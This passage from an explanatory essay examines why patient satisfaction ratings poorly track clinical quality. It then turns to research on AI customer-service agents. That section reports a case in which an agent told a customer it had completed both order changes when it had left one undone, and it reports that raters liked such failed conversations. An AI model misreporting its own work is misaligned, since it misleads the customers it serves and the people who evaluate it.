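Patients also have reasons to want to think well of the people treating them. Burt and colleagues cite a study of patients having planned orthopaedic surgery, *Investigation of the ways in which patients' reports of their satisfaction with healthcare are constructed* (Edwards, Staniszewska and Crichton, 2004). These patients reinterpreted their experiences positively because they felt dependent on the staff and believed they needed to keep a constructive relationship with their doctors.

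A patient who excuses a nurse for being too busy to visit still regards the missed visit as bad, but a patient who reinterprets poor treatment comes to see it as acceptable or even good. She might take a surgeon's brusque answer as a sign of confidence. By the time she fills in the form, she may have no complaint to hide, so a follow-up interview would not find one. Burt and colleagues also cite a study of breast cancer patients by Davoll, Kowalski and colleagues (2013) for a "tendency to excuse" poor care instead of reporting it. People in treatment for cancer have strong reasons to trust their doctors, so a survey of them may be especially poor at detecting failures.

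People may also give higher marks because they like the person serving them, even if they don't depend on that person. Junewicz and Youngner quote a study that explained high satisfaction partly by "the relationship of dependency and friendship between patient and nurse". A patient who enjoys her nurse's company has received something of value, and her high mark reflects that. The mark becomes misleading when a hospital takes it as evidence that the nurse checks the drug chart.

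A study from Paraguay by Das and Sohnesen suggests how much a doctor's personal qualities might matter. David Evans of the Center for Global Development writes on the blog Development Impact that the study found patients were more satisfied with doctors who put more effort into their consultations. But among patients of the same doctor, those who received more effort were no more satisfied than those who received less. Evans concludes that patients were probably responding to something else about the hard-working doctors, and guesses that it was a sunny personality.

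Another possibility is that doctors work hardest on the patients with the most worrying or complicated problems. Those patients might leave less satisfied for other reasons, which would hide any benefit of the extra effort. The comparison is still evidence against the simple view that each patient notices how thoroughly the doctor worked and gives a rating to match.

### What people remember

Patients rate their care from memory, and some moments affect that memory more than others. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier studied patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. Patients reported their pain at short intervals during the procedure and judged the whole experience later. Their later judgements followed the worst pain and the pain near the end, while the length of the procedure made little difference. Psychologists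 call this the peak-end effect.

In a later randomised trial, Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz had doctors prolong the procedure for some patients by leaving the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end. This was uncomfortable, but less so than what came before. These patients had more discomfort in total, yet they remembered the procedure as less painful than the other patients did.

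These patients were judging pain, and ratings of a doctor's listening or explaining may not work the same way. If they do, a consultation that goes badly for eight minutes and ends with two minutes of warmth will get a better mark than its average quality deserves. The woman with the headaches was told at the end that she had nothing to worry about and had a tablet to take. The effect can also lower a rating, as when a good hospital stay ends with a four-hour wait for a prescription. Providers would therefore get better ratings for ending encounters well, which may have little to do with how good the encounters were overall.

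### Agreeing with whatever the form says

After a patient has formed a judgement, the questionnaire can still affect how she reports it. Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Many patient surveys, especially in poorer countries, consist of favourable statements, so a patient who agrees out of habit that "the staff were polite" counts as satisfied.

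In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues (2018) tested whether the wording of survey statements affects reported satisfaction among more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria. They randomly assigned patients to respond to either the usual favourable statements or unfavourable ones, which a satisfied patient has to disagree with. With favourable statements, 95% expressed satisfaction, compared with 87% with unfavourable ones (p < .001), though the size of the effect varied by question. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have received similar care, so the difference of eight percentage points must come from the wording.

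To estimate how much of the satisfaction this explains, suppose that some patients agree with every statement and the rest answer truthfully. Those who always agree count as satisfied under favourable wording and as dissatisfied under unfavourable wording, so their share is the difference between the two results, or 8%. The 87% who were satisfied under unfavourable wording all belong to the other 92%, so about 95% of the patients who answered truthfully were satisfied.

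On this simple model, acquiescence accounts for hardly any of the high satisfaction in these clinics. If it were the main cause, satisfaction would have collapsed when the statements were reversed. But the experiment does not show that the other patients were frank. Someone who is reluctant to criticise the staff will agree that they were polite and disagree that they were rude, so she will appear satisfied under both wordings.

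A survey can ask how polite the staff were, with answers from "very polite" to "not at all polite", instead of asking patients to agree or disagree with a statement. *Patient Satisfaction Measurement* compared the two formats among patients at a public university hospital. It cites a review by Dykema and colleagues (2022) that recommends answers written for the particular question because they yield better data. Such answers may also take more thought, which could be a drawback for patients who are ill or read with difficulty.

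### Who is asking, and where

The Malawian and Ethiopian researchers interviewed outpatients as they left their consultations, presumably with staff nearby. Most of the studies reviewed in *Measurement, determinants and outcomes of maternal care satisfaction in Nigeria* also used interviewers rather than forms that women filled in themselves. The review warns that this may make answers less confidential and less honest, and that women may want to please the staff or protect their future care. It also notes that satisfaction is high in rich countries with better-equipped hospitals, so neither poverty nor the use of interviewers can be the whole explanation.

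Patients might rate a clinic lower when interviewed at home than on their way out for several reasons, so the difference between the two ratings doesn't measure politeness alone. Staff can't overhear a home interview, which should encourage frankness. But by then the patient also knows whether the treatment worked, has forgotten some of what happened, and no longer feels the relief of having finally seen a doctor. An interviewer who goes from house to house will also meet people who stopped using the clinic because they disliked it, and who are therefore missing from interviews at the clinic.

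*Does it matter whether the recipient of patient questionnaires in general practice*, a randomised trial in British general practice, changed only who received the answers. Some patients returned their questionnaires to their own GP's practice and others to an independent researcher. If patients inflated their ratings because they feared the doctor's reaction, those writing to the researcher should have been more critical, but the trial found no difference in satisfaction.

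The result is evidence against a large effect of fear in that setting, and the researchers take it as support for letting practices collect their own satisfaction questionnaires. They did find differences in secondary results, on more detailed questions about consultations and the patients' own behaviour, which they attribute to people wanting to look good. The trial is a weaker test of whether patients excuse or reinterpret poor treatment, because a patient who has talked herself out of a complaint would give the same answer to a researcher as to the practice.

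Fear may well matter more where patients cannot go elsewhere. *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, which studied Syrians using mental health and psychosocial services, warns that people who rely on a few services may avoid negative feedback because they worry about losing access. It adds that people in humanitarian crises often expect little after experiencing poor care and discrimination. Fear and low expectations would both raise ratings, and a high score from a refugee clinic cannot show which was responsible.

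### Using the ends of the scale

People with the same opinion can choose different answers because some avoid the extremes. In the scoring that Burt and colleagues used for GP consultations, a contented patient who ticks "very good" seven times scores 100, while an equally contented patient who reserves "very good" for exceptional care and ticks "good" each time scores 75. If the second habit is more common in one ethnic group or country than another, its patients will appear to receive worse care.

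Mayer, Elliott and colleagues (2016), cited by Burt and colleagues, asked people in the United States to rate standardised descriptions of care. Asian respondents used the extreme answers less than others did. Everyone rated the same descriptions, so the difference cannot have come from the care. The researchers suggest that this difference in how people use the scale may explain some of the racial and ethnic differences in CAHPS scores.

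Avoiding extreme ratings should raise very low scores as well as lower very high ones, but most patients give favourable ratings, so the habit mostly lowers scores. A health service that ignored it might spend money on improving staff manners towards Asian patients who were already treated as courteously as anyone else. It is just as possible to blame the habit for low scores that reflect a real problem, because some patients who give lower marks have received worse care.

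### Who does not answer

All these effects occur among people who return the form, but many people don't return it. About 22% of those invited to take the 2026 GP Patient Survey responded. A low response rate doesn't bias the average if people who respond are similar to those who don't, but in satisfaction surveys the two groups seem to differ.

*Patient satisfaction and survey response in 717 hospital surveys in Switzerland* estimated that the most satisfied patients had about a 70% chance of responding, compared with about 20% for patients whose satisfaction was between 3 and 7. The least satisfied were slightly more likely to respond than those in the middle. These estimates depend on the assumptions of a statistical model, because nobody can observe the satisfaction of people who never replied. The researchers also projected that average satisfaction would have been lower if everyone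 had responded.

The estimated response rates are enough to change a score considerably. Suppose half of a hospital's patients would rate it 10 and the other half would rate it 5, so its true average is 7.5. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second respond, the first group supplies 78% of the forms, and the average on those forms is 8.9, which is 1.4 points too high even though every answer is sincere.

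Reminders bring in some of the missing people. In *It takes patience and persistence to get negative feedback about patients' experiences*, Barron, West and colleagues (2014) used responses from just under 70,000 people to an English inpatient survey in 2009 to compare patients who answered before a reminder with those who answered after one. Critical patients were harder to reach, as the title implies. Suppose the invented hospital sent reminders and raised the response rate of its lukewarm patients from 20% to 40%. Its average would fall from 8.9 to 8.2, so it would look worse because it had tried harder to hear from them.

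### When inflated scores distort comparisons

Inflated ratings distort a comparison between providers only if some providers' ratings are inflated more than others'. Suppose clinic A deserves an average of 3.8 out of 5 and clinic B deserves 4.0. If every patient adds half a point, the clinics score 4.3 and 4.5, so both scores are too high but B is still ahead by 0.2. If patients at A add 0.7 on average and those at B add 0.3, the scores become 4.5 and 4.3, and the worse clinic ranks higher. Uniform inflation therefore harms only absolute validity, while uneven inflation can also destroy relative validity. Patients can differ in how leniently they rate without distorting the comparison, as long as every clinic has the same mixture of lenient and strict patients, because the clinics' averages then rise together.

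If every provider uses the same form in the same way, question wording and survey location come closest to inflating every score equally. They become a serious problem when someone compares results from different surveys. The eight-point gap in Nigeria would look like a real difference in care if one clinic had used the favourable statements and another the unfavourable ones. Even within a single survey, wording inflates only the scores given by people who tend to agree with statements, and one clinic may have more of these people than another.

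Expectations vary much more between groups. In Lewis and colleagues' study, 59.9% of Nigerians rated the adequate visit "very good" or "excellent", compared with 15% of Italians. They had all heard about the same visit, so ranking countries by such answers would put Nigeria far ahead of Italy even if care were the same. Expectations also vary within countries. People with post-secondary education had 0.66 times the odds of accepting the poor visit compared with people who had no schooling, and women had 0.69 times the odds of men. A clinic in a well-educated district may therefore need to provide better care to earn the same score. Adjusting for education and other recorded characteristics, as CMS does in part when it adjusts hospitals' scores for their mix of patients, removes some of this disadvantage. It cannot remove differences in expectations between patients of the same age and schooling.

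Patients are also likely to excuse some providers more than others. They can most easily excuse staff where shortages are obvious, so the worst-equipped hospitals may be forgiven the most. Similarly, dependence on a provider should inflate scores more in a town with one clinic than in a city with twenty. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it. Differences in how often patients choose extreme answers matter when providers serve different ethnic or national groups, but much less when they serve similar ones.

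Non-response tends to shrink real differences between hospitals. If 80% of a hospital's patients would give a 10 and 20% would give a 5, its true average is 9.0. With the Swiss response rates, it scores 9.7. The hospital whose patients are split evenly between 10s and 5s has a true average of 7.5 but scores 8.9. The gap falls from 1.5 points to 0.8, though the better hospital still ranks first. The better hospital would also have a higher response rate, 60% against 45%, because more of its patients are delighted. The Swiss researchers found the same link between satisfaction and response across real surveys. If some hospitals try harder than others to get replies, the ranking could be wrong.

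Even when all patients inflate their ratings by the same amount, the inflation can hide differences near the top of the scale. If patients at one clinic privately rate every visit 4.5 out of 5, patients at another rate every visit 4.7, and all of them add half a point, every visit gets the maximum score of 5. A larger sample cannot recover the difference between the clinics.

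## Patient ratings and the clinical quality of care

The woman with the headaches cannot tell whether the tablet was the right one, and waiting may not help her find out. If the headaches stop, they might have stopped without it. If the doctor should have measured her blood pressure and didn't, she may notice nothing for ten years. Economists call a service like this a credence good, because the buyer has to take its quality on trust even after using it. Car repair is another example, because the owner can tell that the car now runs but not whether the part the mechanic replaced was worn out.

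To judge the tablet, the woman would have to compare what happened to her with what would have happened under a different treatment. A clinician who has her records and knows how the drug performed in thousands of other patients can make a rough comparison, but she can't. Some treatment failures, such as an infected wound, are obvious to anyone, so only part of medicine is a credence good.

Ratings might still be related to the quality of care that patients cannot judge. A doctor who explains things carefully may also prescribe carefully, and a hospital with enough nurses may treat patients both kindly and safely. Managers could then use ratings as an indirect sign of clinical quality. Researchers have tested this by comparing ratings with medical records, clinical targets, complications and deaths.

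### Medical records and clinical targets

Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, compared patients' ratings with the care those patients received. They studied 236 members of two American managed-care plans who were aged 65 or over and at risk of declining health. The researchers used 207 indicators of good care for 22 conditions, including pneumonia, heart disease and urinary incontinence, to measure how much of the recommended care each person received over 13 months, relying mostly on medical records. The patients then rated their health care and answered questions about how well their doctors communicated.

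The average rating was 9 out of 10, but patients had received recommended care only 55% of the time, according to RAND (2006), which ran the project in partnership with the drug company Pfizer. The average rating was therefore a very misleading measure of technical quality. Chang and colleagues also found no significant association between the rating and technical quality after adjusting for patient and clinical factors. The study thus did not show that the ratings had relative validity, meaning that patients who gave a 10 had received more of the recommended care than those who gave an 8. Better communication was associated with higher ratings.

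The study included only 236 patients, and their average rating was near the top of the scale, so the researchers could easily have missed a weak association between ratings and technical quality. Communication was also more likely than technical quality to correlate with the ratings, because the same patients described the communication and gave the ratings. But the researchers matched each rating to the patient's own care, so they should have seen a close relationship between ratings and technical quality if there was one.

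Results for whole practices in England were only slightly more encouraging. *Relationship Between Clinical Quality and Patient Experience* (Llanwarne, Abel and colleagues, 2013) compared 7,759 practices' results in the GP Patient Survey with their scores in the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a national scheme that pays practices for meeting clinical targets. Every correlation was positive and most were statistically significant, but with so many practices even a tiny correlation can be significant. The highest correlation was 0.18, and more than half were 0.11 or less.

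The correlation between overall satisfaction and clinical quality was 0.15. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a practice in the top half for satisfaction has about a 55% chance of being in the top half for clinical quality, compared with 50% for a practice picked at random.

Correlations were highest for access, such as being able to book ahead (0.18) or see a preferred doctor (0.17), and very low for the doctor's manner and communication. One possible reason is that well-organised practices are better both at answering the telephone and at calling patients in for checks. The payment scheme may also have weakened the correlations by encouraging practices to reach similar clinical scores, leaving less variation to correlate with patients' answers.

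Raleigh and Frosini (2009), in *Improving GP services in England*, used the same two sources but concluded more favourably that practices offering a good experience generally also perform well on clinical quality. Both descriptions can fit a weak positive correlation, which is a real tendency across thousands of practices but of little use to someone choosing between two of them.

Results for individual doctors are similar. *Clinical Quality and Patient Experience in the Adult Ambulatory Setting* used data from a large American health system in 2015 and found correlations between doctors' patient-experience scores and their clinical scores of 0.20 for outcomes, 0.12 for vaccination and −0.04 for adherence. None was statistically significant, though the p-values imply a sample of only about 90 doctors.

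### Why hospital averages give better results

The relationship looks much stronger in comparisons between hospitals. *The relationship between patients' perception of care and measures of hospital quality* (Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary, 2010) compared HCAHPS results from 927 American hospitals with measures of how well the hospitals carried out recommended medical and surgical care. Patients' overall ratings and their willingness to recommend the hospital both correlated with technical performance for surgery and for every medical condition examined. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.63, so patient ratings and technical performance shared between 2% and 40% of their variation. Hospitals with better patient ratings also tended to have fewer complications of several kinds, including bedsores and infections caused by treatment.

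Other hospital studies linked patients' ratings to their health outcomes. The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites work by Boulding and colleagues in which greater satisfaction with inpatient care and discharge planning was associated with a lower risk of readmission within 30 days. A 2013 review by Doyle, Lennox and Bell describes two studies of heart-attack patients, one linking better experiences to fewer deaths in hospital and the other linking them to survival a year after discharge.

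A hospital's average rating can be informative about the quality of its treatment even if individual patients' ratings are not. Suppose 80% of patients at hospital A receive the right treatment, compared with 60% at hospital B. Hospital A also has more nurses, who are less rushed and kinder, so its patients rate it 9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8 for hospital B. No patient at either hospital can tell whether the treatment was right, so patients who received the wrong treatment give the same ratings as everyone else. The averages rank the two hospitals correctly on treatment, but within hospital A, a patient who gives a 10 is no more likely to have been treated correctly than one who gives a 7.

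In this example, staffing affects both kindness and treatment, but patients notice only the kindness. Some evidence suggests that patients respond to such conditions. *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Aiken and colleagues in which patients were less likely to rate a hospital highly or recommend it where more of its nurses gave it a poor or failing grade for safety.

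Averaging also removes much of the chance variation between patients, making any underlying relationship easier to see. But averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because Llanwarne and colleagues also averaged patients' answers and found very little relationship. Hospital patients may be better able to notice how well an organisation works because they spend days watching it, while a GP's patient sees a receptionist and a doctor for a few minutes.

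Ratings averaged over still larger groups are harder to interpret. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* found that American counties whose health facilities had lower online ratings had higher mortality. Those facilities may provide worse care, but people in high-mortality counties also differ from people elsewhere in income, health and other ways, and they may rate the same facility more harshly.

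### Outcomes that patients can see or influence

Ratings may predict a patient's health partly because good communication improves it. A woman who understands why she needs blood-pressure tablets is more likely to keep taking them after she feels well. Doyle and colleagues describe a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, in which 125 of 127 analyses linked better communication between doctors and patients to better adherence to treatment. Patients whose doctors had received communication training had 1.62 times the odds of following their treatment. If 50% of patients would have followed it without the training, about 62% would with it.

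The finding about training is more persuasive than a correlation between two survey answers, because a patient's good mood cannot affect whether her doctor attended a course. It may also help explain why satisfaction with discharge planning might predict readmission, since a patient who goes home knowing which symptoms to watch for and whom to call may avoid a second stay.

In these cases the rating reflects something that helps patients recover, but it does not measure whether the doctor chose the right drug. Clear explanations also make a wrong prescription more dangerous, because the patient is more likely to take the drug as directed.

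Outcomes can also influence ratings. King and colleagues describe a study by Kemp and colleagues in which patients who had suffered at least one adverse event in hospital, meaning harm connected with their care, gave lower ratings to their doctors, nurses and overall care. Patients answer HCAHPS after they go home, by which time many know that a wound has become infected or have been readmitted. These ratings contain information about safety, but it comes from failures that patients could see, so it does not show that they would notice an error that did no immediate harm.

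Patients and clinicians also disagree about what counts as an error. Doyle and colleagues mention two studies in which patients' accounts of adverse events matched their medical records, and another in which medical reviewers accepted only 2% of patient-reported errors as real clinical errors. They reclassified most of the rest as misunderstandings or as problems of behaviour or communication.

### Higher satisfaction and higher mortality

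The best-known study against using satisfaction as a sign of clinical quality is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which found that the most satisfied patients were more likely to die. It used data on 51,946 adults who had visited a doctor or clinic in the previous year. The data came from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which interviews a representative sample of Americans over two years.

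In the first year, people answered four questions about how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the five answers into one satisfaction score and divided people into four groups, from least to most satisfied. They compared the groups' health care use and spending in the second year. They could also check death records for 36,428 of these people up to the end of 2006, an average follow-up of 3.9 years. By then 1,396 had died.

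Sick people use more care and die sooner, so the researchers adjusted for how people rated their own health, their scores on a 12-question survey of physical and mental health, and how many of eight chronic diseases they reported. They also adjusted for first-year spending, prescriptions, doctor's visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions, as well as age, income, insurance, smoking and other characteristics.

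After these adjustments, the most satisfied group spent 8.8% more on health care and 9.1% more on prescription drugs than the least satisfied group. Their odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher and their odds of an emergency visit were 8% lower, though the difference in emergency visits could be due to chance. The results for deaths are hazard ratios, which compare the groups' death rates during the study. A ratio of 1.26 means a death rate 26% higher than the least satisfied group's, after adjustment.

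| Satisfaction in the first year | All patients | Without the sickest patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 (comparison) | 1 (comparison) |
| Second quarter | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Third quarter | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Highest quarter | 1.26 | 1.44 |

Only the ratios for the highest quarter were statistically significant, and the ratio of 1.26 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.05 to 1.53. Risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction, although it might be expected to if each increase in satisfaction brought a little more harm.

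Fenton and colleagues suggest that some doctors satisfy patients by agreeing to requests for drugs and tests that have little benefit and can cause harm. But the extra care seems too small to explain the extra deaths. Brenda Sirovich, a physician who responded to the study, was concerned that the 26% excess in deaths was so much larger than the 12% excess in hospital admissions. The additional treatment would have to be remarkably dangerous for a 9% increase in spending to have this effect.

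A more obvious explanation is that very ill people see their doctors often, depend on them and come to like them. These patients would be both more satisfied and more likely to die, even if their care were excellent. Fenton and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this. The more satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health on average. And when the researchers excluded patients in poor health and those with three or more chronic diseases, the hazard ratio rose to 1.44, though it should have fallen if the sickest patients explained the result.

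These replies make the simple version of the objection less likely, but they depend on people's own descriptions of their health. Suppose two women both call their health "good", but one takes a favourable view of most things. She would say "good" even if somewhat ill, so she is probably the sicker of the two, and she also rates her doctors higher. Comparing people who report the same health could therefore make satisfied patients seem more likely to die, whatever their doctors did. Leaving out people who report poor health would not solve this, because she reports good health. The spending figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Before adjustment, the most satisfied group spent less than 2% more than the least satisfied.

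In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, critics Xu, Buta and colleagues reanalysed the data, separating deaths that good medical care could have prevented from those it could not. Satisfaction was associated with the unpreventable deaths, but not significantly with the preventable ones. If bad care explained the link, one would expect the opposite, so the result suggests that the most satisfied patients were sicker in ways that the adjustments missed.

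The reanalysis is not conclusive either. Only some of the 1,396 deaths were classed as preventable by medical care, so a real association with those deaths would be harder to detect. And a death caused by an unnecessary drug might not be counted among them, although it is the kind of harm that Fenton and colleagues had in mind.

When Xu and colleagues analysed the five questions separately, only the one about doctors spending enough time with the patient was significantly associated with mortality. This again points towards illness as the explanation, since doctors are likely to spend longer with sicker patients. More than half the respondents moved to a different satisfaction group within a year, so a single score was a poor guide to how people felt about their care in later years. But that instability would normally weaken an association, so it doesn't explain why the researchers found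 one.

Several of these critics had a professional interest in the outcome because they had worked on the CAHPS surveys, from which Fenton and colleagues took their questions. However, anyone can check the critics' reanalysis against the same public data. The link between satisfaction and spending also appeared in later years of the survey. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used answers from 10,157 adults in 2010 and 2011, and found that better health and higher spending were both associated with higher satisfaction.

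The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that satisfying patients shortens their lives. But it counts against assuming that satisfied patients received good clinical care, because the highest ratings were not associated with lower mortality in a large national sample.

### What the reviews found

Most research on the subject has found more favourable results than Fenton and colleagues did. Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies and counted 429 positive associations between patients' experience and safer or more effective care, and 127 cases with no association. Negative associations were rare. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports that 77% of the studies found a positive association, but Doyle and colleagues counted associations, not studies, and one study could contribute many.

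Such a count does not show how strong the associations were. If statistically significant, a correlation of 0.11 across thousands of practices counts as positive, just as one of 0.63 does. Researchers may also be more likely to publish positive results, as Doyle and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the results concerned adherence, screening or patients' own reports of their health, which communication could influence directly. But positive results also outnumbered the rest by 29 to 11 for objective health outcomes, so patients' moods cannot explain all the positive results. The evidence on technical quality was mixed, and two studies that compared ratings with medical records found no association.

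Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues also found, in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (2014), that better patient experiences went with better adherence, better clinical outcomes and safer hospital care. In *Should Health Care Providers be Accountable for Patients’ Care Experiences?* (2015), they wrote that the vast majority of studies had found either positive associations or none. This is good evidence that hospitals need not sacrifice clinical quality to please patients. Anhang Price and colleagues do not claim that ratings measure clinical quality, and the evidence for that is much weaker, because a study that finds no association counts against it while still supporting the first claim.

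King and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in their August 2026 review of 30 studies of patient experience and safety from 2000 to 2023. Seven studies found associations on every measure, six found none, and 17 found associations on some measures but not others. No study linked better experience to worse safety. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low because the results were imprecise and inconsistent. They work for a charity that provides patient surveys, so they had no obvious reason to play down the association.

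They noticed that all six studies with no association had used only overall ratings or satisfaction scores, and suggested that questions about particular aspects of care, such as communication, may detect safety problems better. This is plausible, since explaining a medicine, or failing to, can directly prevent or cause harm. Their counts can be broken down by the kind of question each study used.

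| Measure of patient experience | Association on every measure | Mixed results | No association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall only (16 studies) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Particular aspects of care (14 studies) | 2 | 12 | 0 |

The studies of particular aspects all found at least one association, but few found one on every measure. Such mixed results are partly what one would expect from asking more questions, because a study that tests ten associations will usually find some that are significant and some that are not, while a study that tests only one cannot have mixed results. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that specific questions track safety better.

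In one study that King and colleagues describe, hospitals' rates of safety problems were related to whether patients said they always received help and had their pain controlled, but not to whether staff had explained medicines or given information about going home. Even a question about patients' experiences, rather than their satisfaction, can therefore indicate safety problems only if it concerns something connected with the harm.

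All 30 studies took place in hospitals or other specialist care. King and colleagues point out that most avoidable harm in general practice comes from diagnostic errors, problems with medicines and delayed referrals. A patient may leave the appointment without knowing that any of these has happened.

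## Satisfaction and task success in customer service, teaching and AI assistants

The results of most customer-service requests are easier to check than the results of medical care. If a customer asks an airline to move her to an earlier flight, the booking system shows whether the airline moved her. Researchers can therefore compare each satisfaction rating with what happened. The comparison is even easier with AI agents, which are language models that can look up and change records as well as chat, because researchers can run thousands of requests and log every step.

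### Conversations that satisfied raters and failed the customer

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), who work at Amazon, studied how companies choose between AI agents. A common method is to have one AI model play the customers and another grade the conversations, then release the agent with the higher grades. Developers often check the grader against people's satisfaction ratings, which makes sense only if satisfaction reflects whether the agent did its job. They tested whether satisfaction does reflect this.

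The researchers used the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, a public set of tests for AI agents. An AI model played the customer, following a script that specified what to ask for and a personality, such as cooperative, impatient or anxious. Afterwards a program checked whether the agent had made the right changes to the company's records. Three people who did not know the outcomes then read 150 transcripts, 85 from retail and 65 from the airline. They saw only the messages that a customer would see, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a combined rating of 5 or more as satisfied.

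| Raters' verdict | Task failed | Task succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (40 conversations) | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied (110 conversations) | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All 150 conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

Of the conversations that raters were satisfied with, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample. Knowing whether raters were satisfied with a conversation therefore gave almost no information about whether it had failed. The comparison with the whole sample matters because if 90% of all conversations had failed, a satisfied rating would have lowered the chance of failure from 90% to 57.5%, and a manager would have been right to pay attention to it.

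With only 40 satisfied conversations, the true failure rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 transcripts is firmer evidence. It was −0.147, so successful conversations had slightly lower ratings, though this could be chance (p = .07). In a sample of this size, that result makes a useful positive correlation very unlikely.

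The raters also scored each conversation for respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would use the service again. None of these scores tracked success either. Of the conversations they rated 5 or more for helpfulness, 63.3% had failed.

Careless rating cannot explain the result, because the three raters agreed closely on satisfaction (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). They were consistently judging something about the conversations other than whether the customer got what she asked for.

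In one retail conversation, for example, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, V-neck shirt in polyester. The agent confirmed his identity, listed the options and told him that it had completed both changes, but it had left one order unchanged. The panel rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7. Neither the panel nor the customer could have known from the messages that a shirt of the wrong colour was on its way.

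### Visible and hidden breakdowns

The transcripts came from 12 versions of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately weakened four of them by limiting how much the agent could write or how many steps it could take. One version had to stop after six steps, which ended every conversation before the agent could finish the task. Its messages were helpful up to that point, and the panel gave it an average rating of 4.64, the second highest of the 12.

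The other three crippled versions also failed nearly every time, but their average ratings were between 2.69 and 3.12, lower than those of all eight working versions. All three had a tight limit on the length of each reply, which can cut off a sentence or a confirmation. A reader can see that something is wrong when a message stops halfway, whereas a conversation that ends early may seem to be going well. Each average comes from only about a dozen transcripts, so the exact order of the versions means little, but the contrast suggests that the raters gave lower scores for breakdowns they could see.

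The overall correlation was not positive, so if the raters marked down most of the crippled versions, they must have rated failures somewhat higher than successes among the working versions. The paper does not establish why, but some customers may have wanted things the company's rules forbid. Those customers would be more pleased by an agent that wrongly granted a refund than by one that correctly refused it, even though only the refusal is a success by the company's standard.

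### A judge with access to the records

Bodhwani and colleagues also had AI models grade about 3,700 conversations from 25 agents. One grader, working like a supervisor, saw the customer's goal and every action the agent took in the company's systems, and was instructed to put following company policy and resolving the request first. Of the 1,460 conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations. The human panel's approval, by contrast, was unrelated to whether a conversation had failed.

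A second AI grader, playing an ordinary shopper, saw only the conversation and judged how it felt. Of the conversations that satisfied this shopper, 32.7% had failed, which is much closer to 40.2%. The shopper's ratings also depended on the customer's personality. In one set of tests, agents succeeded equally often with anxious customers and with sceptical ones who haggled over everything, but the shopper's average satisfaction differed between the two by 1.2 points out of 7.

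The supervisor had more information than the human panel and was also answering a different question, whether the agent had done its job, so people might not judge as well as the supervisor even if they could see the records. The comparison also uses different sets of conversations. On the human panel's sample, 47.6% of the conversations that the supervisor accepted had failed, against 57.3% overall, which is a much smaller improvement. The supervisor too gave the T-shirt conversation full marks, although it had access to the record of the missing change.

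The graders did better at comparing agents. The supervisor's average grades put the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates (a correlation of 0.94). Even the shopper's average ratings had a correlation of about 0.84 with success, calculated from the paper's figures for each agent. As with hospitals, the averages were more informative than individual ratings, perhaps because a more capable agent both converses better and makes fewer mistakes.

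The ranking was much less reliable among agents of similar quality, which are the ones a company usually has to choose between. When two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the supervisor preferred the worse one 31% of the time. The shopper's ratings could also misrank agents whose success rates were further apart. One small model, Qwen3-32B, completed 37% of its tasks and earned an average rating of 5.60 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.53 for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that completed 75%.

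### How far the result reaches

GAUGE is a preprint, released before peer review, and several features of its design may have widened the gap between satisfaction and success. The most important is that the researchers told the human raters, in written instructions, to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. A company that asked its customers whether it had solved their problem might get a more useful answer. However, the panel's helpfulness scores come fairly close to that question, and they did no better.

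The raters also only read the conversations, so they had no flight to catch and could not check their orders the next day. Readers may also miss irritation that a customer would have expressed in a rating. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect users' dissatisfaction with ChatGPT's replies from the message each user typed next. Users had reported being dissatisfied with the reply before 17.8% of these messages. On the researchers' measure, random guessing would score 17.8% and perfect detection 100%. The best method using only what users typed scored about 33%.

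An AI model wrote the customers' messages in GAUGE, so the study could not have missed any real customer's feelings. However, simulated customers tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced the simulated customers in an earlier version of the same benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers were more polite and wordier than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. A simulated customer who politely thanks the agent for a job it has not done may make a failed conversation look better than it would have with a real person. Bodhwani and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch when they repeated part of their study with a different AI model as the customer, so it is not a quirk of one model, though both models could share the same fault.

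The program's result could also be wrong. Other researchers found faulty tasks and scoring in the earlier version of the benchmark. In GAUGE, the airline check followed fixed rules. The retail check relied partly on an AI model, but the model changed the result in only 4.5% of cases.

### A maths tutor's confident mistake

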